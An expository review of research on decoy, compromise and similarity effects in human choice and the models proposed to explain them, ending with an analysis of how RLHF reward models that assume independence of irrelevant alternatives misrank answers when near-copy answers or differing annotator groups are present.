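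In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) argued that the attraction effect may be confined to products described entirely by numbers, such as a toaster oven with a durability of 7.2 and an ease of cleaning of 5.5. The effect typically failed to appear when people tasted a drink instead of reading a rating, or when a photograph showed the quality of a hotel room beside its price. In their view, people can't compare photographs or tastes in the way that makes a decoy work, so the effect may have little practical importance.

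Huber, Payne and Puto, who had first demonstrated the effect, replied in *Let's be honest about the attraction effect*, and Simonson replied in *Vices and virtues of misguided replications*. Spektor and colleagues cite the first reply when they note that people have to detect that the target dominates the decoy. This may be hard to see in a blurry photograph, so a failure to find the effect with photographs might show only that people didn't notice the decoy was worse. Liu and Trueblood cite the same reply to suggest that people with established preferences rely less on comparisons between the options shown.

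The two sides disagree less about the findings than about how much they matter. Spektor and colleagues cite Frederick and colleagues and both replies as agreeing that concrete attributes produce robust effects. If the effect needs a visible dominance relation and no firm prior preference, failures where those conditions are absent don't refute it, but they limit where an analyst should expect it. Numbers can't be strictly necessary, however. Brendl, Atasoy and Samson (2022), in *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli*, point out that animals show the effect without reading numerals, and that people show it, to a smaller extent, when judging the size of geometric objects.

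### Layout, pictures and time

Small changes in how the same options are displayed can remove or reverse the effects. One series of experiments covered by Spektor and colleagues changed only the layout of a table. When each option had its own row, people showed decoy and compromise effects but a reversed similarity effect. When each option had its own column, they showed a similarity effect, a weak or absent decoy effect and a reversed compromise effect. An analyst could therefore infer a stronger preference for the middle option from the row layout than from the column layout.

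Layout alone doesn't determine the direction of the effect, however. Liu and Trueblood's second and third experiments put each option in its own row and still found a reversed compromise effect. The shape of the display also matters in perceptual tasks, where the decoy effect appeared with rectangles close together in a horizontal line but reversed when researchers arranged them in a triangle. *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making*, published in December 2025, still describes findings with perceptual stimuli as inconsistent, though it calls the effect robust in choices about value.

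Spektor and colleagues give several examples in which less precise information weakened the effects:

- Replacing a television's picture-quality score with actual pictures of varying haziness removed the decoy effect.
- Context effects in choices among lotteries weakened when colours and angles, not numbers, conveyed the prizes and probabilities.
- When people learned what gambles paid by sampling them, the compromise effect reversed and the decoy effect shrank, vanished or reversed. The similarity effect stayed the same.
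- Studies of everyday choices among films failed to find robust effects.

Exceptions include some experiments that found robust decoy effects without numbers. But the examples matter for preference data because many real options, such as films, meals and written answers, have no short list of numerical attributes.

Longer deadlines set by experimenters also made the decoy and compromise effects larger. A 1.5-second limit, combined with attributes that were hard to read, effectively eliminated the decoy effect. The similarity effect, however, appeared even when people had only a quarter of a second.

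When people decide how long to take, the decoy effect is again stronger in slower choices. In eight experiments that Spektor and colleagues describe, very fast choices showed a reversed decoy effect and slower ones the standard effect. Liu and Trueblood found the same pattern in all three of their experiments. The similarity effect showed the opposite pattern, with the standard effect in fast choices and a reversed effect in slower ones. An average over all choices can therefore hide two opposite biases, and it may shift if people answer faster.

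Spektor and colleagues report that showing the options one after another can reverse the decoy effect, and that asking people to eliminate options instead of choosing one reduces it. Giving people an explicit reference point can remove context effects. A decoy that is only slightly worse than the target can also make people choose the target less often, because some who would have picked the target pick the decoy by mistake.

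### Shops, websites and pooled results

Laboratory sets usually contain three options, but a shop may display dozens. Devine (2025) therefore looked for the decoy effect in a very large dataset of consumer purchases, where several inferior products might be on sale at once. Wine shoppers in the United Kingdom systematically favoured wines that dominated others on offer, but showed no such bias when no wine was dominated. Frequent shoppers were less sensitive to the effect, which fits the idea that familiarity makes people less susceptible, although purchase records can't rule out that frequent shoppers differ in other ways.

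A test on a flight-booking site had a less favourable result. The site recommended the cheapest and fastest itineraries at the top of the list and sometimes added a third that one of them dominated. Across more than 140,000 search sessions, the added itinerary generally neither increased bookings nor changed the shares of the other two. Prices and durations are numerical, which should favour a decoy effect, so numerical attributes evidently don't guarantee one.

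Pooled results give stronger evidence that IIA generally fails than that the effect has any particular size. The meta-analysis *Asymmetric Decoy Effects on Lower-Quality Versus Higher-Quality Brands* found violations of IIA throughout, but violations of regularity only when the target was the higher-quality brand. Decoys took more share from lower-quality competitors than from higher-quality ones. Equivalent decoys may therefore change the utility gap by different amounts depending on whether they appear beside an expensive product or a cheap one.

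The broader meta-analysis *Where are the context effects?* covered 29,538 observations and found reliable effects on relative shares. It also found that the effects depend on how the options' attributes are arranged, and that nearly all the studies had used one specific arrangement. Its averages therefore describe the choice sets researchers usually build, and may not apply to those that arise in a shop or a dataset.

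### What to assume in a new setting

An analyst can reasonably assume that the utility gap between two options will change somewhat when the other options change, but it is harder to say by how much. In the experiments with many choices per person, adding a decoy or an extreme option typically moved the gap by 0.05 to 0.4, and switching the side it was on moved the gap by up to twice that. Particular option sets can have much larger effects, since the gap shifted by nearly 1 in some founding experiments and by even more in the counting jobs.

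A shift of 0.3 in the estimated utility gap matters most for weak preferences. If someone picks one option 90 per cent of the time, the gap is 2.20, and the preference stays strong after the shift. If they pick it 55 per cent of the time, the gap is 0.20, and the same shift could more than double it or reverse the preference.

The direction of the effect is predictable only under fairly narrow conditions. If the options have clear numerical attributes, each has its own row, people take their time and one option visibly dominates another, the best guess is a modest shift towards the dominating option. When an extreme option is added, it is less safe to guess that the middle option will gain, because many people may want the most extreme option. With photographs, hurried choices or options that people know only from experience, an analyst has little basis for predicting the direction and should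 allow for an error of a few tenths either way. Subtracting a standard correction could make the estimate worse.

Collecting more choices from the same set won't reduce this error, because every choice carries the same bias. An analyst can measure the bias by showing the same pair with different third options, using the layout and time limits of the real setting.

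## Why the options shown change the choice

An analyst can measure how far a third option moves the utility gap between two others, but how to handle the shift depends on its cause. A good enough model of the distortion could recover the value a person places on each option, but only if that value is fixed. Researchers have proposed that the brain codes values relative to the options shown, that people treat the extra option as evidence, that this option redirects their attention, or that people form preferences only when they have to choose.

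### Relative coding of value

Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, so the brain has to fit values of very different sizes into a narrow range. Vision has a similar problem. Black print on white paper looks the same in a dim room and in sunlight because the eye codes light relative to its surroundings. Webb, Glimcher and Louie, in *The Normalization of Consumer Valuations*, apply this idea to choice. They start with the value v(i) that a person places on option i by itself, and use a calculation called divisive normalization to turn it into the value z(i) that the person acts on:

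z(i) = v(i) / (σ + ω (Σ v(n)^β)^(1/β)), where the sum runs over every option n shown.

Here σ is a baseline, ω sets the strength of the normalization, and β sets how much the largest values dominate the sum. The model adds random noise to each z, and the person picks the option with the highest total.

Range normalization divides by the spread of the options instead. Soltani, De Martino and Camerer (2012), in *A Range-Normalization Model of Context-Dependent Choice*, apply it to each attribute separately. In the simplest version of their model,

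z(i) = Σ w(k) (a(i,k) − min(k)) / (max(k) − min(k)), where the sum runs over the attributes k.

The score of option i on attribute k is a(i,k), the weight of that attribute is w(k), and the minimum and maximum come from the options shown.

Suppose hotel A scores 9 for location and 3 for comfort, and hotel B scores 3 and 5. If both attributes count equally, A is worth 12 and B is worth 8. Hotel D scores 1 and 4. B beats D on both attributes but A beats it only on location, so D is a decoy for B. Hotel E, which scores 2 and 5, is also a decoy for B but is closer to it. The table shows the utility gap in favour of A under each rule, with σ at 0 and all other parameters at 1. The noise follows the distribution that produces the logit model, scaled so that the gap is five times the difference in z.

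| Rule | A and B alone | With D | With E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divisive, on whole values | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Range, on whole values | 5.00 | 2.86 | 4.00 |
| Range, on each attribute | 0 | −1.25 | −0.71 |

Divisive normalization turns the values of A and B into 12/20 and 8/20 when they appear alone, and into 12/25 and 8/25 when D joins them. Because it divides both values by the same number, it can never reverse their order, as Webb and colleagues acknowledge. It also depends only on the third option's total value, so a decoy for A and a decoy for B would have the same effect if they were worth the same. The rule therefore can't explain the decoy effect. Webb and colleagues also show that dividing the values is equivalent to multiplying the noise by the same number. The person still values A at 4 more than B, but chooses less reliably when the total value of the options is higher.

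Range normalization by attribute can reverse the order because it changes how much one attribute counts against another. When A and B appear alone, each leads by the full range on one attribute, so they tie. Adding hotel D widens the location range from 6 to 8 and leaves the comfort range at 2. A's lead on location then counts for 6/8, while B's lead on comfort still counts for 1, so B comes out ahead. The tie without D is a weakness of this simple version, since any two options that each win on one equally weighted attribute would tie, even if one lead were large and the other tiny. A realistic version would probably have to account for options the person has seen before.

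Soltani and colleagues tested their model with gambles. For each person, they first found a risky gamble as attractive as a 70 per cent chance of $20. They then showed both gambles with a third, the decoy, for eight seconds, removed one of the three, and gave the person two seconds to choose between the remaining two. People chose an original gamble more often when the decoy was worse than it, and less often when the decoy was better. Decoys far from the original pair had strong effects, while nearby ones had no significant effect. This matches the difference between D and E in the table, and contradicts an earlier model by Tversky and Simonson in which nearby decoys have the most influence.

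The evidence for dividing whole values comes mainly from choices among snacks. In *Normalization is a general neural mechanism for context-dependent decision making* (Louie, Khaw and Glimcher, 2013), people bid for each snack separately before choosing from sets of three. The more valuable the third snack was, the less reliably they chose the better of the other two. Range normalization of whole values predicts the opposite, as the step from D to E in the table shows. Webb and colleagues found that divisive normalization also fitted these choices better than a flexible random utility model, and that the fitted model predicted another group's choices from larger sets. But divisive normalization seems to do worse when people learn values by trial and error. *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning* (2023) found that it didn't describe those values well.

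### An extra option as evidence

People with fixed utilities could still respond to a decoy if they were unsure which option was better. Howes, Warren and colleagues (2016), in *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value*, model a person choosing among gambles, each with a prize and a probability of winning it. She estimates what each gamble is worth to her, with some random error. She also compares every pair of gambles on prize and on probability, judging whether one is better, worse or about equal, and is occasionally wrong. She then combines these observations with her knowledge of the gambles she usually meets, and picks the gamble with the highest expected value.

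A decoy can give a chooser reason to prefer one option to another. Suppose she knows only that the utilities of options A and B and the decoy D come from the same distribution. B then has an even chance of being better than A. If she learns that B is better than D, three of the six possible rankings remain: B, A, D; B, D, A; and A, B, D. These are equally likely, and B is above A in two of them, so the chance that B is better than A rises to two in three. She should therefore pick B, even though she has learned nothing directly about A.

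If a chooser could estimate each gamble's worth without error, the comparisons would add nothing and the decoy would have no effect. In simulations, the effect grew as the estimates became noisier and shrank as the comparisons became less accurate. The simulated chooser also earned more by combining her estimates with the comparisons than by using her estimates alone. Howes and colleagues conclude that the reversals are not evidence of a change in preferences.

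The researchers fitted the model to an experiment published by Wedell in 1991. One problem offered an 83 per cent chance of $12, a 67 per cent chance of $15, and a 78 per cent chance of $10. The third gamble was a decoy, clearly worse than the first. A matching problem kept the first two gambles but changed the decoy to a 62 per cent chance of $13, which is clearly worse than the second. In about 20 per cent of such pairs, people switched between the two main gambles, each time choosing the one that was clearly better than the decoy. The model closely reproduced this rate and the lack of any effect when both main gambles were better than the third. When the researchers fitted it only to how often people switched in the opposite direction, it still predicted a decoy effect, but a larger one than people showed.

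The same model produces compromise and similarity effects, and it predicts that people will choose an option less often when they also see a better one that is unavailable. People in the experiment by Soltani and colleagues behaved this way, but many people choosing consumer goods do not. Howes and colleagues describe a study of 262 people in which 27 consistently showed the predicted pattern, 79 consistently showed the reverse, and 156 showed no clear pattern.

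The claim that these choices are rational depends on where the options come from. A decoy is informative if options arrive more or less at random, but not if a shop has placed it beside the product it wants to sell. It was also uninformative in Wedell's experiment, where the two main gambles were worth about the same and the decoy appeared beside each in turn. People may have brought a habit that works elsewhere into the laboratory. In the simulations, the decoy effect reversed slightly when high prizes always came with low probabilities, so that every gamble was worth the same.

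### Attention and one comparison at a time

Normalization and the noisy-comparison model both process the whole choice set at once. Eye-tracking studies, however, show people looking back and forth between two options on one attribute before turning to another pair. Trueblood, Liu and colleagues build a model from such comparisons in *Attentional Dynamics Explain the Elusive Nature of Context Effects*. While a person compares two options on an attribute, the better one gains preference at a rate equal to their difference on that attribute, and the worse one loses preference at the same rate. The comparisons continue until one option has built up enough preference or time runs out.

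If the person in the hotel example divides her time equally between location and comfort, B gains an average of 1.5 per unit of time when she compares it with D, because it leads D by 2 on location and by 1 on comfort. A gains 3.5 when she compares it with D, because it leads by 8 on location and trails by 1 on comfort. Leaving aside direct comparisons of A and B, the decoy D therefore helps B against A only if she spends more than 2.3 times as long comparing B with D as comparing A with D. She may well do so, since B and D are alike and people look back and forth most often between similar options. If something draws her attention to A and D instead, the decoy helps A.

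Trueblood and colleagues simulated the model and found all three context effects when similar options were compared for longer. The decoy and compromise effects reversed when dissimilar options were compared for longer. They also report support for the model from three experiments, with 317 people in total, that manipulated attention to these comparisons. The model can also explain why some effects change direction depending on whether options are arranged in rows or columns, because the layout affects which options are easy to compare. The noisy-comparison model explains this less easily. A table's layout carries no information about how good a hotel is, so the model would have to assume that the layout makes some comparisons less accurate.

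Noguchi and Stewart also model choice as a series of pairwise comparisons, but in their model, multialternative decision by sampling, the size of each difference matters little. An option gains one unit of evidence whenever one of its attributes wins a comparison. An advantage of 10 per cent counts as a win half the time, and one of 20 per cent nearly always does. The person chooses an option once its evidence is far enough above the average for all the options. Similar values are more likely to be compared, so the target is often compared with the decoy, which it beats.

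People make some of these comparisons with values they remember. For someone with £1, £2 and £7 in mind, a £5 prize beats two of the three amounts, so it has a two in three chance of winning a comparison. Noguchi and Stewart describe an experiment in which shoppers outside a supermarket chose between a 55 per cent chance of 50p and a 15 per cent chance of £1.50. The more prices on a shopper's receipt that fell between the two prizes, the more likely the shopper was to choose the larger prize. The grocery prices contained no information about the lotteries, but they changed how the two prizes ranked among the amounts shoppers had recently seen.

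The same process can change an estimated utility curve. Among the amounts £0, £10, £20, £50, £100, £200 and £500, £200 is larger than five of the seven. Among £0, £100, £200, £300, £400 and £500, it is larger than only two of the six. In another experiment that Noguchi and Stewart describe, researchers drew the sums in a series of gambles from differently shaped distributions, and the estimated value of money changed as the model predicts. People who mostly saw small sums appeared more averse to risk. In this model, people always prefer more money to less, but how much better they judge £200 to be than £100 depends on the other amounts they have seen.

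### A valuable option that nobody can choose

Experiments in which the third option is unavailable could help separate these explanations, because people aren't allowed to choose it. But researchers disagree about what happens. Louie and colleagues had found that a more valuable third snack makes people worse at choosing between the other two, whereas Chau and colleagues reported in 2014 that a more valuable third gamble makes them better at it. Chau's participants saw rectangles whose colour and angle indicated a prize and its probability. After a tenth of a second, they learned that one rectangle was unavailable, and they then had 1.5 seconds to choose between the other two. Chau and colleagues suggested that a valuable third option increases inhibition between competing groups of neurons, which slows the decision and makes it less sensitive to noise.

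*Value-based attentional capture affects multi-alternative decision making* (Gluth, Spektor and Rieskamp, 2018) reports four experiments with 147 people that failed to reproduce this result. When people chose one of the two available gambles, the value of the third, unavailable gamble had no reliable effect on which one they chose. But when the third gamble was more valuable, people tried to choose it more often and were more likely to run out of time. In an eye-tracking experiment with 23 people, more valuable third gambles attracted more looks, and this extra attention accounted for the loss of accuracy. Giving people six seconds to choose instead of 1.5 cut mistaken choices of the unavailable gamble from 5.8 to 0.9 per cent.

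If a valuable option only draws attention in this way, it doesn't change the utility gap between the other two. But an analyst who treated every failure to choose the better gamble as a sign of weak preference would underestimate that gap.

*Consistent patterns of distractor effects during decision making* (2020) defended the original finding, arguing that a valuable third option helps some choices and harms others, even in Gluth and colleagues' data. Kohl, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Intraparietal stimulation disrupts negative distractor effects in human multi-alternative decision-making*, found both effects in 31 people. A valuable third option helped when the other two were close in value and hurt when they were far apart. Magnetic pulses to a part of the parietal cortex previously linked to divisive normalization appeared to weaken the harmful effect. But the weakening depended on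 which side of the screen the third option was on, and the key result was only just statistically significant.

A control analysis by Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Clarifying the role of an unavailable distractor in human multiattribute choice*, casts the most doubt on the helpful effect. They reanalysed five datasets, with 144 people in total, in which participants had also chosen between the same pairs of gambles without a third. They assigned each of these pairs the value of the third gamble shown with it in other trials. People chose better when that value was higher, even though these trials had no third gamble, so something about the pairs themselves must have made the choices easier.

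Cao and colleagues found that people seemed to add prize and probability rather than multiply them. Suppose two gambles both pay £1, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and two others both pay 50p, with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3. The expected values differ by 10p in each pair, but the sums of prize and probability differ by 0.1 in the first pair and 0.2 in the second. Someone who adds will find it easier to choose between the second pair. In the experiments, pairs that were easier in this way tended to appear with more valuable third gambles.

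Once the researchers allowed for adding, the only overall effect left was a modest harmful one. The third gamble's position also had clear effects. When the third gamble was close to the better available gamble but worse than it, people chose the better available gamble more often. When the third gamble was the better of the two, they chose the available one less often. A model called selective integration explained these results best. It reduces an option's score on each attribute according to how the option ranks on that attribute. For example, it might leave the top score alone, halve the middle one and cut the lowest by 90 per cent. Hotel B would then be worth 6.5 beside D, but only 2.8 beside a hotel that scored 4 and 6, while A would be worth 9.3 in both cases. Models that normalized only whole values couldn't reproduce this pattern.

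*Distractor effects in decision making are related to the individual's style* (2024) likewise found no average effect across five datasets with 144 people, but the effect varied with how each person combined prize and probability. Together, these experiments suggest that the third option's position on each attribute matters more than its overall value. They favour explanations based on comparing attributes, but they don't settle whether people have fixed utilities.

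### Preferences formed at the moment of choice

Some researchers think people have no stored utilities for context to distort. Srivastava and Schrater, in *Rational inference of relative preferences*, model a person who knows only which options turned out best in the sets she has seen before. They illustrate this with an example from Luce and Raiffa in which a diner chooses salmon over steak, but switches to steak after learning that the restaurant also serves frog legs.

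In Srivastava and Schrater's version, the diner has learned from experience to score salmon 0.7 and steak 0.3 in cheap restaurants, and the reverse in good ones. She infers from the short menu that the restaurant is probably cheap, so she orders salmon. If seeing frog legs on the menu makes her think there is an 80 per cent chance that the restaurant is good, salmon scores 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 0.38, and steak scores 0.62, so she orders steak. They conclude that a theory of context effects has to abandon absolute utility.

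The diner's choices don't show that she has no settled view about food. She could have fixed utilities for a well-cooked steak, a burnt steak and a piece of salmon, and seeing frog legs on the menu would still change her mind, because they are evidence of how well the kitchen cooks. Her choices do rule out a single utility for "steak" as the menu describes it, which is a serious problem for an analyst who records only menu items. Srivastava and Schrater themselves give conditions under which their diner would act exactly as if she had a fixed ranking, so choices made under those conditions couldn't distinguish her from a diner who has one.

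Context effects also occur when people are judging a fixed quantity, as in the rectangle experiments, so changes in choice alone can't show that people construct their preferences. Stronger evidence comes from influences that carry no information about the options, such as the prices on a supermarket receipt. Webb and colleagues also cite many studies in which people's valuations of single items conflict with their choices between pairs, which is hard to explain if both come from one stored value.

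However, the distortion may enter memory before anyone makes a choice. In two experiments reported in *The timescale and direction of influence of a third inferior alternative* (2025), people learned the values of several options and then estimated them. When the worst of three options was relatively valuable, people gave lower estimates for both of the better ones, even before the choice phase of the experiment. This counts against the idea that people keep accurate values in memory and distort them only while choosing. Asking people to rate options one at a time therefore won't necessarily remove the influence of other options.

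In a study using counting jobs, Liu and Trueblood found no reliable evidence that experience makes people's preferences less dependent on context. But none of the evidence rules out a mixed case, in which someone has firm values for a few familiar things and works out the rest while choosing.

### What an estimate of strength would measure

If divisive normalization is right, a correct estimate of strength measures the difference between the values a person places on two options separately. An analyst could recover it by multiplying the difference in z by the divisor for that choice set. For hotels A and B, 0.2 × 20 and 0.16 × 25 both give 4. This requires knowing the value of every option shown, including those nobody chose. Under range normalization by attribute, a correct estimate would measure the difference in weighted attribute scores before rescaling. The analyst would also have to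 set a standard range for each attribute, because the range determines how much a point of comfort is worth in points of location.

In the noisy-comparison model, the analyst wants to estimate the difference in utility that the person would see if she could evaluate both options without error. The gap estimated from her choices doesn't measure this directly, whether the pair is shown alone or with a decoy, because it also reflects how much evidence she had about which option was better. The analyst would have to model that evidence to separate it from the utilities, and De Peuter and colleagues have developed a version of the model that can be fitted to choices.

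If attention drives the effects, an estimate of preference strength measures the differences between the options' attributes, weighted by how long the person spends on each comparison. The analyst could calculate what the person would choose if they gave every comparison equal time, but would need a reason to treat that as their real preference. In multialternative decision by sampling, the estimate would measure how much more often one option wins attribute comparisons than the other, given the attribute values the person has in mind.

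If people construct their preferences as they choose, an analyst can estimate only a tendency to pick one option over another from a specified choice set under specified conditions. The analyst could average this tendency over the choice sets a person usually faces. The average might predict her behaviour well, but it would change if she began to face different sets, even if nothing else about her had changed.

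## What goes wrong when a reward model assumes IIA

Most reward models account for none of these mechanisms and use the logit formula, which assumes IIA. Even if the other options shown don't influence any annotator, the models' scores can be badly wrong when annotators disagree with one another and some of the answers are near copies.

### How near copies split the vote

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a reward model to train an AI system. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) show in *RLHF and IIA* how this can go wrong in a simple population. Sixty per cent of people prefer one kind of answer and 40 per cent prefer another. The two kinds might be conservative and liberal commentary on the same event. Each person likes all answers of their preferred kind equally.

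If people see one answer of each kind, 60 per cent choose the majority's kind and 40 per cent choose the minority's. The difference between the two scores (the fitted gap) is then ln(60/40), or 0.41 in favour of the majority's kind. If they see two answers of the majority's kind and one of the minority's, the majority splits evenly, so each of its answers gets 30 per cent and the minority's answer gets 40 per cent. A reward model that reproduces these shares has to score the minority's answer higher than each of the others by ln(40/30), or 0.29, even though 60 per cent of people would still choose either of the majority's answers over the minority's. The same similarity effect appeared among the commuters when blue buses joined the red ones.

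In practice an AI system usually generates the answers, so the mix varies from set to set. Let p be the majority's share of people, z the share of generated answers that are of the majority's kind, and n the number of answers in each set. Xu and colleagues prove that with enough data the minority's kind gets the higher score if

p < F(z), where F(z) = (z − zⁿ) / (1 − zⁿ − (1 − z)ⁿ).

Sets that contain only one kind of answer carry no information about the gap between the kinds. In the remaining, mixed sets, the average fraction of answers that are of the majority's kind is F(z). If both kinds had the same score, the reward model would predict that people pick the majority's kind with frequency F(z), but they pick it with frequency p. When p is smaller than F(z), training has to give the majority's kind a lower score than the minority's kind.

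A mixed pair always has one answer of each kind, so F is 1/2, which matches the formula's z(1 − z) / [2z(1 − z)]. A majority is more than half, so pairs never cause the failure in this population. A mixed set of three has either two answers of the majority's kind or one, with odds of z to 1 − z. The average fraction is therefore (2/3)z + (1/3)(1 − z) = (1 + z)/3.

Xu and colleagues ran simulations with p = 0.6 and z = 0.8. For those values, the table shows F and the gap a reward model would fit with unlimited data.

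| Answers per set | F | Fitted gap in favour of the majority's kind |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.66 | −0.30 |
| 5 | 0.70 | −0.50 |
| Very many | 0.80 | −0.98 |

With three answers, p equals F and the two kinds tie. With four, the estimated gap has the wrong sign. As the sets grow, F approaches z, so in large sets the majority's kind scores lower whenever its share of the answers exceeds its share of the people. This is perverse because a system that already produces mostly what people like fills the sets with near copies of those answers, which lowers their scores.

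In the simulations, systems trained on pairs almost always produced the majority's kind, while systems trained on larger sets produced the minority's. Xu and colleagues prove the same result for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the AI system on the choices without a separate reward model. The result is this extreme partly because of their set-up. Training penalises the system for moving away from its original behaviour, but in their formula this penalty has less weight as the dataset grows, so with enough data even a tiny gap determines which kind the system produces. If the penalty and the average score always had equal weight, a gap of −0.30 would only reduce the majority's share of the output from 80 to 75 per cent.

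### The experiment with generated answers

Xu and colleagues tested the argument on a real reward model using the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" OpenAI's GPT-3.5 tended to give a short answer, and its successor GPT-4 a longer one that might mention the Manhattan Project. They built two training sets of 800 queries each. Every query had one answer from each model in the first set, and one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers in the second.

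The researchers also used GPT-4 in place of annotators. They asked it to choose 30 per cent of the time as someone who wanted a concise answer, and 70 per cent of the time as someone who wanted to learn more about the question. It picked a GPT-4 answer about 70 per cent of the time, whether the set contained one or three. They then trained reward models built on a small version of Google's PaLM 2 and tested them on 1,000 new pairs.

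The reward model trained on pairs predicted the preferred answer in about 70 per cent of tests and almost always scored the GPT-4 answer higher. The reward model trained on queries with four answers was right in less than 50 per cent of tests and tended to score the GPT-3.5 answer higher. A rough calculation gives the same reversal. If 30 per cent of choices go to the only short answer and the three long ones split the rest, each long answer gets about 23 per cent. The fitted gap changes from 0.85 in favour of the long answer with pairs to 0.25 in favour of the short one with four answers.

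Xu and colleagues make a slip when they explain this step. They describe an annotator who picks a concise answer over one informative answer two times in five, and state that under IIA, adding two more informative answers would raise this rate to two times in three. Under IIA, the rate would fall to 2 times in 11. A reward model would predict two in three for the pair if it were trained on sets of one concise and three informative answers in which the annotator still picked the concise answer two times in five.

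The experiment shows that a real reward model can fail in the way the theory predicts, but it provides little evidence about human annotators because every chooser was simulated, and language models can have context effects of their own. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) reports that removing a survey answer that a language model hardly ever chose changed the relative probabilities of the remaining answers. Xu and colleagues also present results for only one question, although they say that other questions gave similar results.

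The researchers also chose the three-to-one mix. If each query had contained two short and two long answers, each short answer would have received about 15 per cent of the choices and each long one about 35 per cent, and the fitted gap would have been 0.85, the same as with pairs. The failure therefore comes from the uneven number of near copies, and it isn't evidence that people show decoy or compromise effects when they judge text.

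### What pairs fix and what they leave

Because annotators usually compare pairs, Xu and colleagues don't consider the flaw pronounced in standard practice. But some applications record choices from larger sets. For example, a support worker may pick one of several replies suggested by a system or write her own.

Xu and colleagues mention that developers could convert a choice among several answers into pairwise choices, and warn that this may have other flaws. The obvious conversion, which counts the chosen answer as beating each of the others, doesn't help in their three-answer example. There, 40 per cent of people choose the minority's answer and 30 per cent choose each majority answer, so the minority's answer beats each majority answer more often than it loses to it. The estimated utility gap is still ln(40/30) in the wrong direction. Asking people to rank all three answers would solve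 the problem, because 60 per cent would place each majority answer above the minority's.

Some training methods fail even with ordinary pairs. Inclusive learning, which aims for a system whose output reflects the range of people's preferences, scores each answer by the log of its probability. If 60 per cent of people prefer one kind of answer and the rest prefer another, each answer of the majority's kind should be 1.5 times as probable as each of the minority's. But if there are 10 possible answers of the majority's kind and 100 of the minority's, the majority's kind makes up only 15/115 of the output, or 13 per cent. Xu and colleagues suggest that the method would therefore favour long answers, since there are more ways to word them.

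The standard method has a different weakness with pairs. An answer's rank can depend on which other answers are in the dataset, even though each annotator sees only two at a time. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study hidden context, their term for anything that affects annotators' choices but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity. They prove that with unlimited data and randomly drawn pairs, the reward model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often, on average, people prefer it to the others.

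Suppose a dataset contains a short answer, a long answer and a padded version of the long one. From best to worst, 70 per cent of people rank them short, long, padded, and the other 30 per cent rank them long, padded, short. Developers collect the same number of choices for every pair. The table shows the gap that the reward model would fit as developers add answers to the dataset.

| Answers in the dataset | Average win rate, short | Average win rate, long | Fitted gap in favour of short |
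|---|---|---|---|
| Short and long | 70% | 30% | 0.85 |
| Short, long and padded | 70% | 65% | 0.16 |
| Short, long, padded and a near copy of padded | 70% | 77% | −0.27 |

In every row, 70 per cent of annotators choose the short answer when they see it beside the long one. The long answer gains because it always beats the padded answers, while the short answer beats them only 70 per cent of the time. The padded answers act like decoys for the long one, although they don't change how any annotator chooses between short and long. An analyst who saw only the scores couldn't distinguish this shift from a real decoy effect.

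### Agreement in place of strength

Pooling choices this way also loses information about how strong each person's preferences are. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. If 80 per cent of users prefer an answer that leaves the grant out, the fitted utility gap is 1.39 in favour of that answer. The gap would be the same whether the information mattered slightly to the other 20 per cent or decided whether they could afford college.

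Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pairwise choices still yield a correct ranking by average utility if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation, independently, to every answer. They also prove that no method can recover even this ranking from pairwise choices in every case, however much data it has. The grant example shows why, because the same recorded choices fit both a population in which mentioning the grant does more good than harm on average and one in which it does not.

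Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that the error in estimating annotators' average utility gap has no upper limit, whichever method developers use. This holds even with two annotators and two answers, and when each annotator follows the logit model exactly. If one annotator picks x over y 99 per cent of the time and the other 21 per cent, their pooled share for x is 60 per cent. That share implies a gap of 0.41, but the average of their own gaps is 1.64. With 99.99 and 20.01 per cent, the pooled share is still 60 per cent, but the average gap is 3.91.

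### Reward learning that resists near copies

Procaccia and colleagues also propose a fix for part of the problem. They call a method robust to approximate clones if adding an answer very similar to an existing one barely changes any score. The standard method lacks this property even on pairwise data, as the third row of the short-and-long example shows. Their alternative weights each answer by how much of the space of possible answers lies closer to it than to any other answer in the dataset. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of its two answers' weights.

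Procaccia and colleagues illustrate the weights with three points at corners of a square. The two at opposite corners each have a weight of 0.375, and the one between them has 0.25. Adding a fourth point very close to one of the opposite corners gives that corner and its near copy a combined weight of 0.42, while the other opposite corner falls only to 0.34 and the point between them to 0.24. The copy takes its weight mostly from the point it resembles. They prove that these weights make the scores robust to near copies, provided that annotators value similar answers similarly.

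They tried both methods on answers to the prompt "Describe Paris". OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote the answers and simulated three types of annotator, who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. With the standard method, answers about romance had the highest average score, but adding near copies to the dataset put art first. With the weighted method, the averages stayed roughly the same. Like the Oppenheimer experiment, this one used a single prompt and simulated annotators. Procaccia and colleagues say it doesn't show how common the problem is, and that real answers to such a prompt may not fall into such distinct groups.

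In the short-and-long example, weighting would undo the effect of adding the second padded answer but not the first. If each of the three distinct answers has a weight of one third, and the two padded versions split their third, the fitted gap stays at 0.16, compared with 0.85 for the two original answers alone. Robustness to near copies is therefore a much weaker condition than IIA, which would require the gap to stay the same whatever answers were added to the dataset.

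The method also needs a measure of similarity. The experiment used the distance between embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent text. Two medical answers that differ by one digit in a dose may have very similar embeddings, but annotators who notice the digit will value them very differently.

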